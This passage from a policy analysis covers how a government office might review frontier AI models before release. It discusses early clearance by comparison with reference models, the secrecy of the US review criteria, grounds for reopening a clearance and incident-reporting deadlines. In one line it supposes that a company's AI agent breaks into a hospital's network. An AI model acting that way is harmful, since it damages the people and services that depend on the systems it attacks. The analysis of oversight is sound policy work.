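Plover scores 34 percent on the hacking test, compared with 36 percent for the best open-weight model. With only 200 tasks, Plover could be anywhere from 12 points behind to 8 points ahead. Plover can't qualify on its score, which is too high. The open-weight model can't serve as a reference because no government has reviewed it. Plover's developer has a reasonable marginal-risk argument, so the reviewer might accept a 10 percent chance of failure instead of 1 percent. But the reviewer can't yet show that the chance is below 10 percent, and nobody could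 recall Plover if clearing it proved to be a mistake.

The reviewer therefore keeps Plover in review and asks for a longer comparison with the rival. If Plover proves no better than the rival at any dangerous skill and makes a successful attack no cheaper, the reviewer can end the hold. Waiting longer would protect almost nobody, because criminals could already download an equally useful model.

### Secret or published criteria

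Developers can plan for a procedure like this only if they know the rules, but the American government has fought to keep its framework secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for a copy under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). According to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), officials replied on October 30 that all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. One was a seven-page document dated July 31 called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

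The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations and legal advice. The last exemption is an odd one to apply to a finished policy that officials have already discussed with companies.

The best argument for secrecy is that published criteria would help attackers. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* points out that publishing the criteria would show sophisticated adversaries what the government checks and what it doesn't, though the administration has not made this argument publicly. A foreign intelligence service would be especially interested in a dangerous skill that the government didn't test for. Developers could also tune their models to pass known tasks.

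These are good reasons to hide the test tasks and any gaps in them, but not the whole procedure. De Mooy points to export controls, under which the government has long published technical limits, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods classified. An AI review office could likewise publish the form, the order of checks, the vetoes, the deadlines and the name of the deciding official.

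Whether to publish the score limit is harder to decide. Attackers would learn little from a published limit on a secret test, because they couldn't run the test. But a developer couldn't run it either, so it couldn't tell how close its model was to the limit. The office could solve this by publishing a practice test of similar difficulty, so that a developer could estimate its score before applying.

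Secrecy also hides mistakes. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the classified criteria won't go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, wrote on X that developers can refuse to join the program, but their models can still be labeled covered frontier models. Developers can't see or challenge the benchmark used to assign that label.

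The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared government agencies would still make the final decision.

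The objection is strong. If the NSA set the threshold too high, every screen based on it would have the same flaw, and adding more screens wouldn't help. But the proposed assessors would be only partly independent, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. The federation accepts that another assessor would take time. To avoid slowing each early clearance, the centers could audit the benchmark and its threshold twice a year and recheck a sample of past decisions.

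Smaller developers complain that secrecy favors the companies that have seen the rules. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would get the details, though Fortune (2026) reported that some small companies attended the August briefing. Semafor reports that firms left out may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. According to Nolan, developers of open-weight models also worry that if their models can't go through the review, customers may prefer closed ones that seem to have government approval.

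These complaints matter for triage because smaller developers' models are often far behind the frontier, which makes them among the easiest to clear. If those developers don't submit their models, the office reviews mostly hard cases, and the public learns less about the easier ones. Small developers depend on the published rules, while a large company can afford staff in Washington to find out informally what officials want.

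De Mooy calls for the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. The office should add how many models it cleared early, how many of those clearances it later reopened and what the random full reviews found. Outsiders could then judge, without seeing the test tasks, whether the criteria were working.

### What reopens a clearance

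An early clearance applies to one version of a model, used in a particular way, and depends on what testers knew at the time. The European code requires developers to update their risk report when any of this changes enough to undermine their safety argument. A reviewing office could reopen an early clearance on similar grounds.

| What happens | What the office requires | What the developer may do meanwhile |
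|---|---|---|
| The developer changes the model | Comparison with the last fully reviewed model | Keep selling the old version |
| The model gets new tools or more computing power per task | New capability and behavior tests | Offer the model without the change |
| The developer wants to release the weights | A full review for open release | Keep the model on its own servers |
| The model causes a serious incident | An investigation and new tests | Continue only the uses that remain safe |
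| Testers find the reference model unsafe | A new reference or a full review | Depends on the danger found |

Under the code, a developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for a new assessment must finish that assessment before the change goes on sale. This is a good rule for early clearance too, because the developer gains nothing by launching first and asking later. The office should exempt changes that can't affect the result, such as a new color scheme for the website, or it will spend its time on trivial requests.

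New tools can matter as much as new training. De Mooy adds that several AI agents working together can create risks that tests of a single model may miss. A clearance should therefore list the tools and other agents the model may use.

Once people have downloaded the weights, officials can do little more than warn likely victims and stop using the model as a reference. A clearance for use on the developer's servers should therefore never extend to an open release.

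The office needs to hear about incidents quickly. The code gives developers two days to report a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights, and ten for a death. Near misses and incidents involving a similar model are also grounds for updating the risk report. If one company's agent breaks into a hospital's network, the office should recheck other models that passed the same tests.

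### When the reference model proves unsafe

If a model was cleared by comparison and its reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months under the code to find another reference model or complete the parts of the full assessment that it skipped.

A six-month limit may be reasonable for a less urgent problem, such as a reference that has become outdated because testers have developed better methods. It is much too long if testers discover that the reference helps people make biological weapons, because the new model may have the same ability and could stay on sale for half a year. In that case, the office should require the developer to block the dangerous use within days and keep it blocked until testers have examined the new model.

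One bad reference can affect many clearances. If eight models left review early because of the same reference, full reviews of all eight would take 160 staff-weeks at the earlier illustrative rate, or about two-fifths of CAISI's estimated yearly capacity for this work. The office should keep a register of which clearances depend on which reference and, if a reference proves bad, retest the most widely used and most capable models first.

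The American government has kept a faster but vaguer way to reverse a decision. In the June letter lifting export controls on Anthropic's models, the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change, as DW and Cybersecurity News (2026) report. The department had already shown that it could act within days. But "circumstances change" could mean almost anything, including a new jailbreak, a foreign theft or a political dispute, so Anthropic can't know in advance what would end its right to sell the models freely.

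An office that clears models early should combine the speed of the American power with the European code's specific grounds for reopening a clearance. Because the American scheme is voluntary, the developer would have to accept those grounds as a condition of leaving review early. If the developer then refused to cooperate, the government would have to rely on export controls or another existing law, which might not be suited to the danger.

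The office can reopen a clearance without switching the model off. De Mooy notes that Anthropic's customers learned during the 19-day shutdown that they could lose a critical supplier without warning. Hospitals and banks build their own services on these models, so a sudden withdrawal can also cause harm. If the danger allows, the office should let existing customers keep using the model while it retests it, or restrict only the dangerous function.

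A clearance should also expire after a fixed time, even if nothing seems to have changed. The code waives its six-monthly report updates if the model's abilities, behavior and tools are unchanged. That exception is risky because elicitation keeps improving. A short retest every six months, with the best tools then available, would show whether the original safety margin was large enough.
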